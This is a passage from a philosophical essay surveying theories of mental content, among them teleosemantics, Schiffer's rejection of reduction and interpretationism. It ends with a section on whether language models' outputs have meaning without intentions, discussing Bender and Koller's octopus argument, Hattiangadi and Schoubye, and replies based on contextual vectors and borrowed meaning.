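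The philosopher Nicholas Shea proposed a less extreme view in 2018. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) reports that on his account Swampman has no settled contents at first, but acquires them as he learns from the results of his actions. Shea starts from outcomes that a system produces robustly, meaning even when conditions vary. Such an outcome counts as one of the system's functions if some process has stabilised it, such as evolution, learning from feedback, deliberate design, or the outcome's contribution to keeping the organism alive. Inner states get their content from relations to the world that explain how the system achieves these outcomes.

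Suppose Swampman is thirsty and reaches to the left for a tap. He gets a drink, so he does it again the next day. Learning has now stabilised this way of getting water. One of his inner states guides his arm to the left and usually occurs when the tap is there, which explains why he gets a drink. The state therefore represents that the tap is on the left, and it will be false if a plumber moves the tap and Swampman doesn't notice. Training might give functions to the states of an artificial neural network in much the same way.

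Shea's view is easier to accept than Millikan's, and it does not make content depend on ancestors. But Swampman reaches for the tap in the same way on the first morning as on the second, and it is odd that only the second reach involves a belief that could be true or false. Shea can reply that the first success was a fluke, whereas the second can be explained by what worked before.

### Whether content could be independent of behaviour

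Fodor held that to believe something is to have a representation with the right content that plays the functional role of a belief. On this view, a state's role makes it a belief or a desire, and something else, such as a law connecting it with horses, determines what it is about. Schwarz, in *Mental content and functional role*, argues that this cannot be correct. A desire for coffee tends to make Smith do whatever he believes will get him coffee. Suppose that his state has this role, but that its causal connections give it the content that horses can fly. It isn't a desire for coffee, because it has the wrong content. It isn't a desire, belief or hope that horses can fly either, because it only makes him do what he believes will get him coffee. Schwarz concludes that no such state is possible. It would be possible if role and content were independent, so a state's role must constrain its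 content.

Fodor and Lepore had raised a similar problem for two-factor theories. Fodor could reply that creatures with such badly matched states would soon have died out. That might explain why we never find such a state, but not why it seems impossible.

Schwarz extends his objection to theories based on evolutionary purpose, but their defenders have a better reply. They can agree that a state's role constrains its content and explain how. On Papineau's theory, a desire's content is the result that natural selection favoured it for producing. A belief's content is the condition under which the actions it leads to would satisfy the desire. If Smith wants food and a belief sends him to the fridge, the belief is that there is food in the fridge, because only then would going there get him any. *Teleosemantics* applies the same idea to vervet monkeys, which run into trees at one alarm call,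 look up at another and look down at a third. The calls mean leopard, eagle and snake respectively, because those are the dangers for which the responses are appropriate. So a state whose function is to get people coffee could not mean that horses can fly.

This reply makes a state's content depend on what the state was for, which may differ from what it does now. If a stroke rewired Smith's brain so that his desire for coffee made him water the garden, Papineau could call it a malfunctioning desire for coffee. That is plausible if the state still has some of its usual effects, but less so if it has none. The reply also implies that Swampman's state, which sends him to the kitchen for coffee, is not a desire for anything. Schwarz's argument therefore seems to succeed against theories on which causes alone fix content, but it loses most of its force against teleosemantics, on which behaviour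 also helps to fix content. This makes teleosemantics more like conceptual role semantics than its emphasis on evolution suggests.

### What someone would have to know about a system

On all of these theories, a neuroscientist who had a frog's complete wiring diagram and could predict its every movement would still need other facts to work out the contents of its states. To apply Dretske's later theory, she would need to know what each state indicated when it acquired its function, and in what conditions. For Fodor's, she would need to know which of a state's causes would stop affecting it if others did, and for Rupert's, what the frog had encountered. Millikan's theory makes content depend on what had to be true for ancestral frogs to benefit from using the state, while Neander's makes it depend on what their eyes could detect. On Shea's account, she could also study the frog's own lifetime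 to find out which outcomes it achieves reliably, what has stabilised them and which relations to the world explain its success.

Cao observes that historical theories fit poorly with psychology and neuroscience, where researchers freely posit representations. They rarely investigate how a state evolved before saying what it represents. This objection is not decisive, because William Harvey worked out that the heart pumps blood long before anyone knew about natural selection, and a scientist may similarly identify what a state represents before she can explain what makes it represent that. A harder problem is that even a complete history might not settle which of several contents a state has. In a comment on The Brains Blog's *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, the philosopher Frances Egan says that no current informational or teleological account can pick out contents as precise as those we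 usually attribute to people. Millikan and Neander, for example, could agree on every fact about the frog's ancestors and still disagree about what the frog sees.

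## Accepting meaning and content without a reduction

After trying harder than most to reduce meaning to speakers' intentions, Stephen Schiffer concluded in *Remnants of Meaning* (1987) that it could not be done. He examined the leading theories of meaning and content, including his own, and rejected them all. He still thought that words have meanings and that people have beliefs, but he no longer hoped for a correct philosophical theory of what either consists in.

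### What a belief would be a relation to

A Gricean analysis has to cover everything anyone might mean, so it needs a variable, as in "someone who means p intends an audience to believe p." Whatever "p" stands for must be something that a speaker can mean and an audience can believe, so the analysis seems to require that believing be a relation between a person and a thing believed. As Hofweber explains in *From Remnants to Things, and Back Again*, Schiffer had another reason to want such a relation. He thought that any compositional theory of English would have to treat "Smith believes that it is raining" as stating a relation between Smith and whatever the clause "that it is raining" refers to. The words in the clause would have to determine what it refers to.

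If the Gricean programme is right, the clause that states what Smith believes cannot refer to an English sentence. If it did, Smith's belief would get its content from the meaning of the sentence, which is supposed to come from beliefs and intentions like his. The remaining candidates for what the clause refers to are propositions and sentences in an inner code.

Maya, the cook, can believe that a jar contains table salt and doubt that it contains sodium chloride. If propositions consist of the things and properties they are about, she believes and doubts the same proposition. Followers of the German logician Gottlob Frege therefore build propositions out of ways of thinking about things. Schiffer could find no suitable candidates for these ways of thinking. If Maya's way of thinking of salt is a description, such as "the white stuff that tastes salty", then someone who has never been able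 to taste anything apparently can't share her belief. If it is the whole conceptual role of "salt", hardly anyone can share her belief.

With an inner code, Maya could have two symbols for one substance. But we would have to explain in non-semantic terms what gives the code's sentences their truth conditions, and Schiffer thought that no available explanation worked. He argued by elimination, so his conclusion depends on how complete his list of candidates was, and philosophers developed much of the theory of biological function after he wrote.

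### Why functional role does not define believing

Even if there are suitable propositions, a reduction has to say what it is to believe one. A functionalist would look for a psychological theory that pairs each proposition p with a role R(p), and then say:

x believes p if and only if x is in a state that has the role R(p)

Schiffer thought that neither common sense nor science would supply such a theory. We know from common sense that people who look out of the window at rain usually come to believe that it is raining. But a blind person can believe this too, so the belief's role cannot require seeing rain, and for similar reasons it cannot require hearing or feeling it. If we leave out perception, the remaining connections with inference and action may fit several propositions equally well. Burge's patient is another difficulty, because his state can have the same role in two communities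 but be a belief about arthritis in only one of them.

Scientists might find a better theory than common sense provides, but nobody knows what it would be. It might not sort people's states the way ordinary belief reports do. For example, it might divide what we call the belief that it is raining into several kinds of state with little in common.

A functionalist could answer the case of the blind person by allowing many alternative causes, and Burge's case by extending roles to other speakers. Nothing Schiffer said rules this out in principle. But someone would have to write the theory, and they couldn't use what the person believes to decide which causes to include.

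### Understanding without a compositional theory

Schiffer concluded that belief is not a relation to a content. He inferred that English has no compositional theory of meaning, because it contains the word "believes". This was surprising, since many philosophers rely on compositionality to explain how we understand new sentences.

He replied with a thought experiment about a listener who thinks in an inner code. When a speaker says "The cat chased the dog", the listener forms an inner sentence that records the words. A mechanism then turns this sentence into another one, which functions as the belief that the speaker said that the cat chased the dog. The mechanism responds only to the shapes and order of symbols. A limited set of rules could therefore handle endlessly many new sentences without any rule specifying what a word refers to or when a sentence is true.

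This is a convincing account of how somebody could process language without consulting a theory of meaning. But the listener understands the speaker only if the inner sentence has the right content, and we still need to know why new inner sentences have the contents they do. Schiffer later argued that a compositional theory would not help, because we can't fully explain why even a simple symbol like the one for "dog" means what it does. Pagin seems right to object, in a review of *The Things We Mean*, that one fact can explain another even if we have no explanation of the first. If we know what "dog" and "cat" mean, we can explain what many sentences mean without knowing why those words mean what they do.

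Hofweber has a different objection, which is that a word's semantic value need not be what the word refers to. A compositional theory gives every word a semantic value, which it uses to calculate when sentences are true. "Very" and "most" have semantic values but do not refer to anything. The name "Peter" refers to Peter, but its semantic value may be the set of all his properties. Clauses like "that it is raining" could therefore have semantic values without referring to propositions, so Schiffer's doubts about propositions do not show that English lacks a compositional theory. Even if English did lack one, that would not show that the clauses do not refer.

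### The no-theory theory

Schiffer called his new position the "no-theory theory" of meaning and content. It combines physicalism about things with a kind of dualism about sentences. Smith's belief that it is raining is a state of his neurons, and no non-physical item or property in him makes it a belief about rain. But the sentence "Smith believes that it is raining" is true, and no sentence of physics or neuroscience means the same thing or could define it.

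Schiffer denied that a phrase in a true sentence has to stand for a property that is either physical or nonphysical. On his view, "Smith believes that it is raining" can be true even if "believes that it is raining" stands for no such property of Smith. An older example of Quine's makes this easier to accept. Smith can do something for his friend's sake, and it would be silly to ask what sakes are made of, or to conclude that nobody ever does anything for anyone's sake.

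Schiffer also had to explain sentences such as "There is something that Smith and his friend both believe", which seem to be about things believed. He took this sentence to be true because "Smith believes that … and his friend believes that …" is true when we fill both blanks with certain words, the same in each. But there are probably things to believe that no English sentence expresses. Hofweber considers an object that has no name. No English sentence says on every occasion that Bill Clinton is heavier than that object, but someone standing in front of it could say "Clinton is heavier than this". Hofweber thinks that if we count what people could say in some situation, we can make sense of every good example of a proposition that English cannot express. Schiffer's general approach may therefore survive the problem, although his original version does not.

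The philosopher Louise Antony replied that Schiffer had overlooked a reduction, the representational theory of mind. On this theory, believing something is having an inner sentence with the right content and the role of a belief. The brain processes these sentences according to their form, as a computer does, which explains how thoughts can cause one another in ways that make sense given their contents. Antony argued that the theory escapes Schiffer's objections to other reductions and solves problems facing his own view, which leaves the link between the physical and the mental unexplained. The theory explains more about how thinking works than Schiffer's view does. But it is not a complete reduction until someone explains what gives the inner sentences their contents, and Schiffer thought that theories of an inner code failed at that step.

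### Schiffer's return to propositions

By 2003, when he published *The Things We Mean*, Schiffer had changed his mind again. He now held that "that Fido is a dog" refers to a proposition, and that we can be sure the proposition exists because we can always move from the first of these sentences to the second:

Fido is a dog.

That Fido is a dog is true.

The second sentence seems to add only a term for a proposition to the first. Schiffer called things we can introduce this way pleonastic. On his new view, propositions are not built out of anything, so he no longer had to find suitable parts for them.

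There must be some limit on which entities we can introduce this way. Sainsbury (2005), in *Pleonastic Explanations*, discusses the "wishdate", defined as a person whose existence is guaranteed by somebody's wishing for a date. Wishing for a date cannot bring a person into existence, so Schiffer required that new entities be conservative, much as Belnap did with the rules for "tonk". Adding them must not let us draw new conclusions about everything else. Pagin thinks this requirement is too weak. He defines a "quee" as something that exists wherever there has been a bee. Quees meet the requirement, although we surely don't need them.

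Schiffer said little about why he changed his mind. His main complaint about his earlier view was "if that was the solution, then what the hell was the problem?" If two people agree about everything Smith believes, but one adds that the things he believes do not really exist, Schiffer could no longer see what they disagreed about. Hofweber replies that they disagree about what the "that"-clause does in a sentence reporting a belief, which is an ordinary question about language. He also points out that if the disagreement made no sense, that would be no reason to switch sides.

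Hofweber wants to return to the earlier view about these clauses, though not to Schiffer's argument for it. His own evidence includes a contrast that Schiffer had already discussed, which these two sentences illustrate:

Smith fears that it will rain tomorrow.

Smith fears the proposition that it will rain tomorrow.

If "that it will rain" refers to a proposition, it should refer to the same thing as "the proposition that it will rain". But "Smith fears that it will rain" describes a worry about the weather, whereas "Smith fears the proposition that it will rain" describes a fear of a proposition. Schiffer answered that we cannot always swap terms for the same thing. Even if Pavarotti is the greatest tenor, we can say "the Italian singer Pavarotti" but not "the Italian singer the greatest tenor". In *Schiffer's New Theory of Propositions*, Hofweber objects that the Pavarotti swap fails only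 because it breaks a rule of grammar. Both sentences about Smith's fear are grammatical, and one can be true while the other is false.

A defender of propositions could say that "fears" expresses a different relation in each sentence. Hofweber thinks this would show at most that propositions are the semantic values of such clauses. The positive evidence that the clauses refer is not conclusive either. It includes the inference from "Harold and Fiona both believe that there is life on Venus" to "There is something they both believe". Sainsbury points out that we can also infer from "Harold and Fiona both weigh 150 pounds" that there is something they both weigh, but few people would conclude that having a weight is a relation to an object called 150 pounds.

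Hofweber has the stronger argument, but reductionists gain little whichever side is right. If propositions exist, we still have to explain what makes Smith believe one rather than another. Schiffer came to accept propositions again, but he did not return to the Gricean programme. In a paper in the *Croatian Journal of Philosophy* (2017), he argues that the programme fails because nearly everything people say is vague. If Smith says that it is cold outside, for example, there seems to be no exact temperature below which what he means is true, so it is hard to identify one proposition that he intends his friend to believe. Schiffer adds that every other existing programme has the same problem. If so, vagueness gives us no reason to prefer a rival to Grice, and the problem may be how philosophers think of propositions rather than what they say about intentions.

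### Content as the best interpretation

Donald Davidson, Daniel Dennett and David Lewis all thought we can say something informative about content by asking how someone could work out what a person thinks. On their views, roughly, a person's thoughts and words have whatever contents the best interpretation of that person would assign to them.

Davidson imagined an interpreter who starts with no knowledge of a speaker's language. Suppose she notices a man accepting the sentence "Es regnet" when it is raining nearby and rejecting it when it is not. The sentence might mean that it is raining, but it might also mean that the sun is shining, if the man always gets the weather wrong. She cannot tell what he means without knowing what he believes, or the reverse, so she assumes that he is mostly right and mostly consistent, and works out both together. Davidson thought this assumption of charity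 was more than a useful method, because a creature whose states made no sense on any such interpretation would have no beliefs.

In Dennett's version, anything has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. To do this, we work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. We could predict that a lectern will stay put by supposing that it wants to, but this tells us nothing we did not already know from its weight. Treating a chess player as an agent lets us predict moves that we could not work out from physics.

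Lewis wanted a reduction, so he started from all the physical facts about a man called Karl and asked which assignment of beliefs, desires and meanings best fits those facts and some general principles about how people think and act. If we can state the principles without presupposing any particular content, they and the physical facts would fix what Karl means. Davidson thought this impossible, because what counts as reasonable is not a physical matter. He started instead from a fact about the mind, that the speaker accepts certain sentences as true.

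Explaining thoughts through interpreters may seem circular, since interpreters have thoughts themselves. All three can reply that an interpretation can be the best one even if nobody produces it, just as a chess position can have a best move that no player finds. Cases where several interpretations are equally good are harder to deal with. Davidson compared such interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius, which use different numbers to record the same temperatures. The comparison is plausible when the interpretations differ over whether a man is stubborn or merely sure of himself, but much less so when one of them takes "Felix" to refer to Rex, although Davidson was willing to accept even that.

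### Meaning as a norm

Other philosophers think reduction fails because meaning something has consequences for what a person ought to do. If Leila means addition by "plus", she ought to answer "125" when someone asks her for 68 + 57, even if she is tired and disposed to say "115". We could use a complete description of her brain to predict what she will say, but apparently not to determine what she should say. According to Jones (2011), Kripke took this to be a reason to reject every naturalistic or reductive theory of meaning before considering any evidence.

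In the argument, "ought" is supposed to follow from "correct". But "125" is correct because it is the sum of the two numbers, and calling an answer correct may mean only that it is true. If Leila wants to mislead a thief about the combination of a safe, perhaps she ought to say "115", but she still means addition. A defender can say that a special sort of "ought" concerns only the use of words, but then we need a reason to believe in it besides the fact that some answers are true and others false.

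Even if meaning is normative, it is irreducible only if norms are irreducible. The people who correct Leila's sums are part of the natural world, and so are their reactions to her mistakes. Brandom would answer that corrections can themselves be proper or improper, so each stage of the explanation depends on further norms. Anyone who accepts this gives up the reduction but can still hold that Leila means addition. That claim could be true in the same way as the claim that she ought to keep a promise.

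### Language before belief

The Gricean programme explains the meanings of words in terms of speakers' thoughts. Speaks (2003), in *Three Views of Language & the Mind*, argues that this gets the order of explanation backwards for many beliefs. On the alternative he calls communitarian, a person's beliefs depend on the contents of her perceptions and on what she is disposed to do, which includes using sentences that already mean something in her community. The novelist can hope that she owns her copyright partly because she speaks a language that already contains the word "copyright".

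Speaks's view is compatible with dogs having beliefs. A creature without a language still perceives and acts, and some beliefs may depend on perception and action alone. This makes the account of belief less unified, since it needs one explanation for beliefs that depend on language and another for those that do not. That seems acceptable, because a dog could surely believe that there is food in its bowl, but not that inflation has fallen.

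We still need to know what gives public words their meanings. If conventions do, and conventions consist of beliefs about what other people do and believe, the account is circular. Speaks acknowledges this threat and considers explaining action before belief, so that what people do with words could come first. But much of what people do with words depends on their intentions, which he leaves out of his account. He set out only to show that a view of this kind is possible. He also starts from the contents of perceptions and so takes some content for granted, which is a problem for anyone who wants a reduction.

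### From no reduction to no facts

Suppose that every attempt at reduction fails. Some philosophers would conclude that there are no facts about what anyone means or believes. The argument would go as follows:

1. Facts about meaning do not reduce to physical facts, or to any others that a scientist would recognise.
2. Every fact either is one of those facts or reduces to them.
3. So there are no facts about meaning.

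The first premise is a strong claim, because failing to find a reduction does not show that there isn't one. But the argument mostly depends on the second premise, and people who accept it draw very different conclusions. Quine agreed that nobody could translate talk of beliefs into the language of physics, and concluded that such talk had no place in serious science, although he thought it useful in daily life. Fodor accepted something close to the premise but was certain that people have thoughts, so he concluded that there must be a reduction. Schiffer reasoned similarly when he was younger, but when he came to think that reduction was impossible, he gave up the second premise rather than his belief that words have meanings. Davidson also rejected the second premise. Gifford (2016), whose dissertation Antony supervised, likewise argues that we can believe in mental content without first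 reducing it.

The best reason to accept the second premise is causal. Smith takes his umbrella because he believes that it is raining. If events in his neurons are enough to move his arm, a belief separate from those events would not contribute to the movement. But this argument shows at most that Smith's belief is a physical state. Schiffer and Davidson agreed that it is, and denied only that we can define "believes that it is raining" in physical terms. Other sciences seem to be in the same position. Every banknote and bank transfer is a physical thing or event, but we cannot define money in physical terms, and nobody concludes from this that money doesn't exist.

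A weaker version of the premise requires only that all facts supervene on physical facts. This is much easier to believe, but it does not support the sceptical conclusion, because supervenience does not require reduction.

The conclusion also seems to undermine itself. As Jones points out, if nobody means anything by any expression, then the sentence used to state this is meaningless, and so cannot be true. This is a good reason to think that one of the premises is false, though it does not show which. We have much better grounds for believing that "It is raining" means something than for believing that every fact must reduce to facts of some favoured kind.

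Someone who gives up the second premise but keeps supervenience still has to explain why two physically identical worlds could not differ in what people mean. An identity would explain this, just as water's being H₂O explains why we cannot change how much water is in a glass without changing how much H₂O is in it. The explanation is harder to find if meaning is not identical with anything physical. The later Schiffer thought that we could at most make such connections seem less mysterious, and Pagin complains that Schiffer says little about what this would involve.

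## Whether a language model's words have meaning without intentions

Suppose Smith asks a chatbot what the capital of Spain is, and it replies, "Madrid is the capital of Spain." Most people would say the reply is a true English sentence. But if words mean something only because of what someone intends by them, and the chatbot intends nothing, the reply may be no more meaningful than marks the wind leaves in sand. Whether the chatbot itself meant that Madrid is the capital is a separate question. Carl meant nothing when his sleeve knocked the lever and flashed his headlights, but the flashes still had a meaning in his town.

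### The octopus

The best-known argument against meaning in language models is older than ChatGPT. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system cannot learn what a language means if its training data contains only linguistic form, such as strings of letters. They defined meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents:

M ⊆ E × I

People use expressions to convey intents, such as a request to open the window. A text contains only the expressions, so adding more text does not supply the intents. Bender and Koller thought that the standing meanings of English words raise the same problem, because these also connect words with things outside language.

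In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An extremely clever octopus taps the cable and learns to predict one islander's replies, although it has never seen anything on land. One day it cuts the cable and starts replying in his place. It copes well with small talk. When the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has built, the octopus congratulates her, because the man used to respond to similar messages that way. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it can't give a useful answer. GPT-2, a model from 2019, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar question.

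Today's chatbots give sensible answers to questions like this, but that doesn't refute the argument, because their training usually goes beyond form. Developers train many of them on images as well as text, and on tasks with checkable results. Bender and Koller said their argument did not apply to systems that learn from more than form. They also conceded that even a collection of computer code may contain tests pairing a program's inputs with its outputs, which would give a suitably equipped learner some access to what the code does.

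In any case, their argument is about what a system can learn, and someone can produce meaningful words in a language she has not learnt, as a traveller does when she reads a sentence aloud from a phrasebook. If a model's words mean nothing, there must be some further reason.

### The argument from intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, offer such a reason. We can set out their argument as follows:

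1. Words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models do not have those attitudes.
3. So the words that language models produce are meaningless.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye start with ambiguous words. Suppose Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Whether she is talking about a flying mammal or a piece of sports equipment seems to depend on what she intends. Now suppose she believes it is the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Her listeners will naturally take her to mean the cricket bat. Yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge that what she said was false, which suggests that her intention matters more than the interpretation that best fits the situation. They allow that Sita could repeat someone else's remark about a bat without knowing which kind that speaker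 had in mind. What she reports then depends on the original speaker's intention.

Many other words raise the same issue. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", "she" and "her" could each refer to either woman. If Malik is 130 centimetres tall, he is tall for a five-year-old but not for a human being, so whether "Malik is quite tall" is true depends on the comparison.

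These cases show at most that intentions select among meanings that words already have. To extend the argument to all words, Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that the same marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, and that the conventions of any actual language are arbitrary. Something has to connect a particular use of a word with one set of conventions. If Sita says that there is something in the boot, she may be talking about footwear in Canadian English or part of a car in British English. They hold that the connection comes from her beliefs about what the words mean, her intention to express a certain proposition, and her expectations about how people will interpret her.

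This may seem far too much to ask of a child, so they require only implicit attitudes, which people show in what they do but may be unable to put into words. Sita has a separate concept for each kind of bat. Her implicit intention to talk about the animal consists in the fact that a thought containing her concept of the animal explains what she says. This is much less than Grice required, since she needs no intention about her audience recognising her intentions. It avoids most of the problems that two-year-olds raise for Grice's account.

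The step from "bat" to all words is still hard to accept. The boot example also involves a choice between two existing meanings. If nothing settled that choice, Sita's sentence would be ambiguous but not meaningless, and it would be false on either interpretation if the boot in question were empty. Many of a chatbot's sentences are much less ambiguous. To show that "Madrid is the capital of Spain" means nothing when a chatbot produces it, Hattiangadi and Schoubye have to show that only the producer's attitudes could connect it with the conventions of English.

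### Whether a model treats every "bat" alike

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons to deny that models have even implicit attitudes. One is that models split text into tokens that are often fragments of words, because the splitting depends on how often strings of letters occur, not on what they mean. Another is that the same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in its vectors indicates that they stand for pieces of language.

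Neither reason is very strong. People also have to divide a stream of sound into words. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, give the example of "I want a racket", which can sound just like "I want to rack it". And a neuron's firing does not indicate whether the signal began with a sound or a smell, so if a state needed a label of its source to concern language, the states of human brains would not concern language either.

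Their argument about "bat" rests on the false claim that a model encodes the word in the same vector whether it refers to a mammal or to sports equipment. They conclude that nothing inside the model could make its output about one rather than the other.

This is correct about the vector with which the computation begins. If "bat" is a single token, it starts with the same vector every time. But the layers then change that vector in ways that depend on the earlier tokens. Here is a toy version with two numbers per vector, in which a higher first number goes with words about animals and a higher second number with words about sport:

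- "bat" starts as (1, 1)
- "vampire" starts as (4, 0)
- "baseball" starts as (0, 4)

Suppose that a layer adds half of the previous word's vector to the vector for "bat":

"vampire bat": (1, 1) + ½(4, 0) = (3, 1)

"baseball bat": (1, 1) + ½(0, 4) = (1, 3)

The two occurrences of "bat" began with the same vector and now have different ones. Real vectors contain thousands of numbers, few of which are so easy to interpret, and training determines how much each token contributes. But context changes real vectors too, so the claim that a model encodes "bat" identically in every context is false of its activations.

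Any change of context would alter the numbers somehow, so the differences need not correspond to different senses. Stone and Stojnić explain why training should produce differences that do. Texts about tennis rackets tend to contain words like "serve", while texts that use "racket" to mean a noise tend to contain words like "din". A model predicts such words better if it treats the two uses differently. They cite two studies that found evidence of this in BERT, a model that Google released in 2018. Andy Coenen and colleagues (2019) collected the vectors for "die" in many sentences and found separate clusters for the verb, the object that people roll in games and the German article. Aina Garí Soler and Marianna Apidianaki (2021) found that BERT's vectors also reflect how many senses a word has and how cleanly those senses divide.

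Coenen and colleagues also found a weakness. When they joined two sentences that used a word in different senses, its vectors became more likely to resemble those for the wrong sense. BERT also uses the words on both sides of a gap, whereas a chatbot usually works from left to right. If a chatbot begins a text with "A bat is stuck in the window", its vector at "bat" cannot reflect anything that comes later. But chatbots' answers suggest that they distinguish senses somewhere. After a question about flying mammals, a chatbot mentions the bat's wings, and after one about cricket it mentions the handle. The starting vector for "bat" is the same in both cases, so the activations that lead to these continuations must differ with the context.

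Hattiangadi and Schoubye could give up their claim about "bat" and say that a model merely sorts occurrences of the word into two groups, neither of which has anything to do with animals or cricket. That is a better objection, but it depends on what could give activations content rather than on ambiguity.

### Words that nobody intended

Human speech also raises problems for the claim that meaning requires intentions. Suppose a quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" by a slip of the tongue. As Stone and Stojnić point out, her answer is false and she loses the point. If a word had its ordinary meaning only when the speaker intended to use it, "rats" would have been meaningless. In another of their examples, a doctor means to text his child "Don't forget the test at 4pm" but accidentally sends the message to a nurse. If the nurse tests a patient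 at four, she has misunderstood what the doctor meant, but it would be bizarre to tell her that the message meant nothing.

On Stone and Stojnić's account, people produce a particular word when a mechanism in the brain selects it from a mental store, and the word has its ordinary meaning because a causal history connects the stored item to the occasion when someone first introduced the word. This selection is fast, automatic and prone to error, which would explain Sita's mistake as well as Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account does. Her language system selected the word for the animal, so she said something false about a cricket bat. Stone and Stojnić think that language models select words in a broadly similar way, so the words the models produce are English words with their ordinary meanings.

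They deny that intentions are needed even for pronouns. "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him" can describe Liz reacting to what Phil did, in which case "him" is Phil, or two similar acts, in which case "him" is Stanley. In their view, once we know which connection the sentence expresses, rules about how sentences fit together determine who "him" is. Their evidence is that people find it odd to say that Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan and George W. Bush absolutely worships her. Listeners could easily work out that the speaker means Thatcher, but the sentence still sounds like a mistake about Reagan's sex. This is good evidence that grammar restricts pronouns, but weaker evidence that intentions play no part, because something still has to determine which connection the sentence expresses, and the speaker's intention is an obvious candidate.

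The slips have a limitation too, because the contestant who said "rats" by mistake still intended to speak English and answer the question. Her slip shows that a word can have meaning even if the speaker did not intend to say it, but it leaves open whether a word could have meaning if nobody intended anything at all. To find out, we need to look at cases where whatever produced the words plainly has no mind.

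### Borrowed meaning

A photocopier has no intentions, but a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is as meaningful as the original. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this derivative meaning. A copy can have it even if nobody intended to make the copy. If a page blew into a faulty photocopier and got copied, the names on the copy would still refer to the same people as the names on the original.

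A language model mostly produces sentences that are not in its training data, so Lederman and Mahowald have to explain how new sentences could inherit a meaning. They first imagine a program that picks single words at random from a large body of text. Each word would be a copy of a meaningful one, but if the program happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the word order would be accidental, and they judge that the sentence as a whole would mean nothing. They then imagine a program that replaces the name in a sentence someone has written. It might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program has preserved the structure of the original sentence.

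They suggest that models preserve something more general, which they call intelligibility. A string of words is intelligible if someone could understand it by following the conventions of the language. Their rough test asks what would happen if the training data changed. Models that learn from intelligible text reliably produce intelligible text, and a model that learnt from gibberish would produce gibberish. The words therefore get their meanings from the texts that people wrote, and the models' sensitivity to intelligibility combines those words into meaningful sentences.

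Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply by imagining a community that speaks English*, a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings. Its members have written exactly the same texts as English speakers in our world. A model trained on their texts would have the same weights and produce the same outputs as one trained on ours. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that models respond to statistical patterns and not to intelligibility.

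This would show that nothing inside a model determines whether its words belong to English or English*. But the same is true of a photocopier. If it copied a page from the English* community, the copy would look like a page of English but mean whatever the English* original meant. Lederman and Mahowald can say that the two models' outputs differ in meaning because different people wrote their training texts, just as Oscar₁'s word "water" differs in meaning from Oscar₂'s. The example also changes what the texts mean but leaves them just as intelligible to the people who wrote them, so the model has not failed Lederman and Mahowald's test.

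The case of English* is still useful because it rules out some accounts of why a model's words mean what they do. If meaning depended only on a model's present workings, both models' words would have to mean the same thing, but they could mean different things if meaning depended on the models' histories.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen also appeal to history. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain Mandelkern and Linzen's view with the example of Lucy, who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this, she is still talking about Peano, even though what she says is false because Kurt Gödel proved it. Since she knows nothing else about Peano, she must be relying on how other people use his name. Mandelkern and Linzen think that a model can rely on a linguistic community in the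 same way, because its training data consists of words that people have used meaningfully.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a name requires an intention. In an example of Kripke's, someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to her pet aardvark. When she calls the aardvark "Napoleon", she is not talking about the emperor, because she does not intend to use the name as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen had anticipated this objection, saying that any such intention would have to be very slight, perhaps only a general intention to belong to the community, and that they knew of no clear argument that models could not have it.

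There may be a simpler reply. The aardvark's owner fails to refer to the emperor because she has taken the extra step of starting a new use of the name. It doesn't follow that those who carry on the old use must also take an extra step. The philosopher Steffen Koch thinks that a model's design makes it carry on using names as its training texts do, and so plays the role that intentions play for people. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* objects that training treats the texts only as data about which words follow which, much as one might count how often "and" occurs in books of philosophy without caring what they say. But counting a word doesn't lead anyone to go on using it, and some of the essay's evidence about how the model works comes from ChatGPT's descriptions of itself, which are unreliable.

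Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever proposed in 2021 that a system can refer to the dominant causal source of the information it received in training. On this view, "Peano" refers to Peano if most of what the training texts associate with the name comes from him, even if some of it is wrong. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that millions of people are called Muhammad, so if a model has one vector for the name and its dominant source is a famous boxer, a message telling another Muhammad his credit score would refer to the boxer.

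The example relies on the mistaken assumption that the name has the same vector in every context. But it does show that the proposal cannot consider training alone, because the bank's customer probably affects the model only through the text it receives at the time. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also object that most effects do not represent their causes. This is a serious problem if the causal source has to explain why the output is a name at all, but less so if something else, such as copying, makes the output a use of an English name and the causal source only has to determine whose name it is.

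### New names and designers' intentions

Copying cannot straightforwardly explain names that a model invents. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT to choose a historical figure, make up a new name for them and describe their life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, sat on the Committee of Public Safety and was executed. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although nobody had used it for him before. People usually introduce a name by intending to refer to someone with it. Lederman and Mahowald therefore take such cases as some evidence that models have intentions, at least on views like Dennett's, on which something has intentions if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well.

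Stone and Stojnić offer an explanation that doesn't rely on intentions. They think that if a friend played the same game with another revolutionary in mind, but muddled the facts and gave a description that fitted only Robespierre, the text would still be about Robespierre. If so, the description can determine whom the new name refers to. The words in the description, including "the French Revolution", can inherit their meanings in the ordinary way, so the name's reference would derive indirectly from those inherited meanings.

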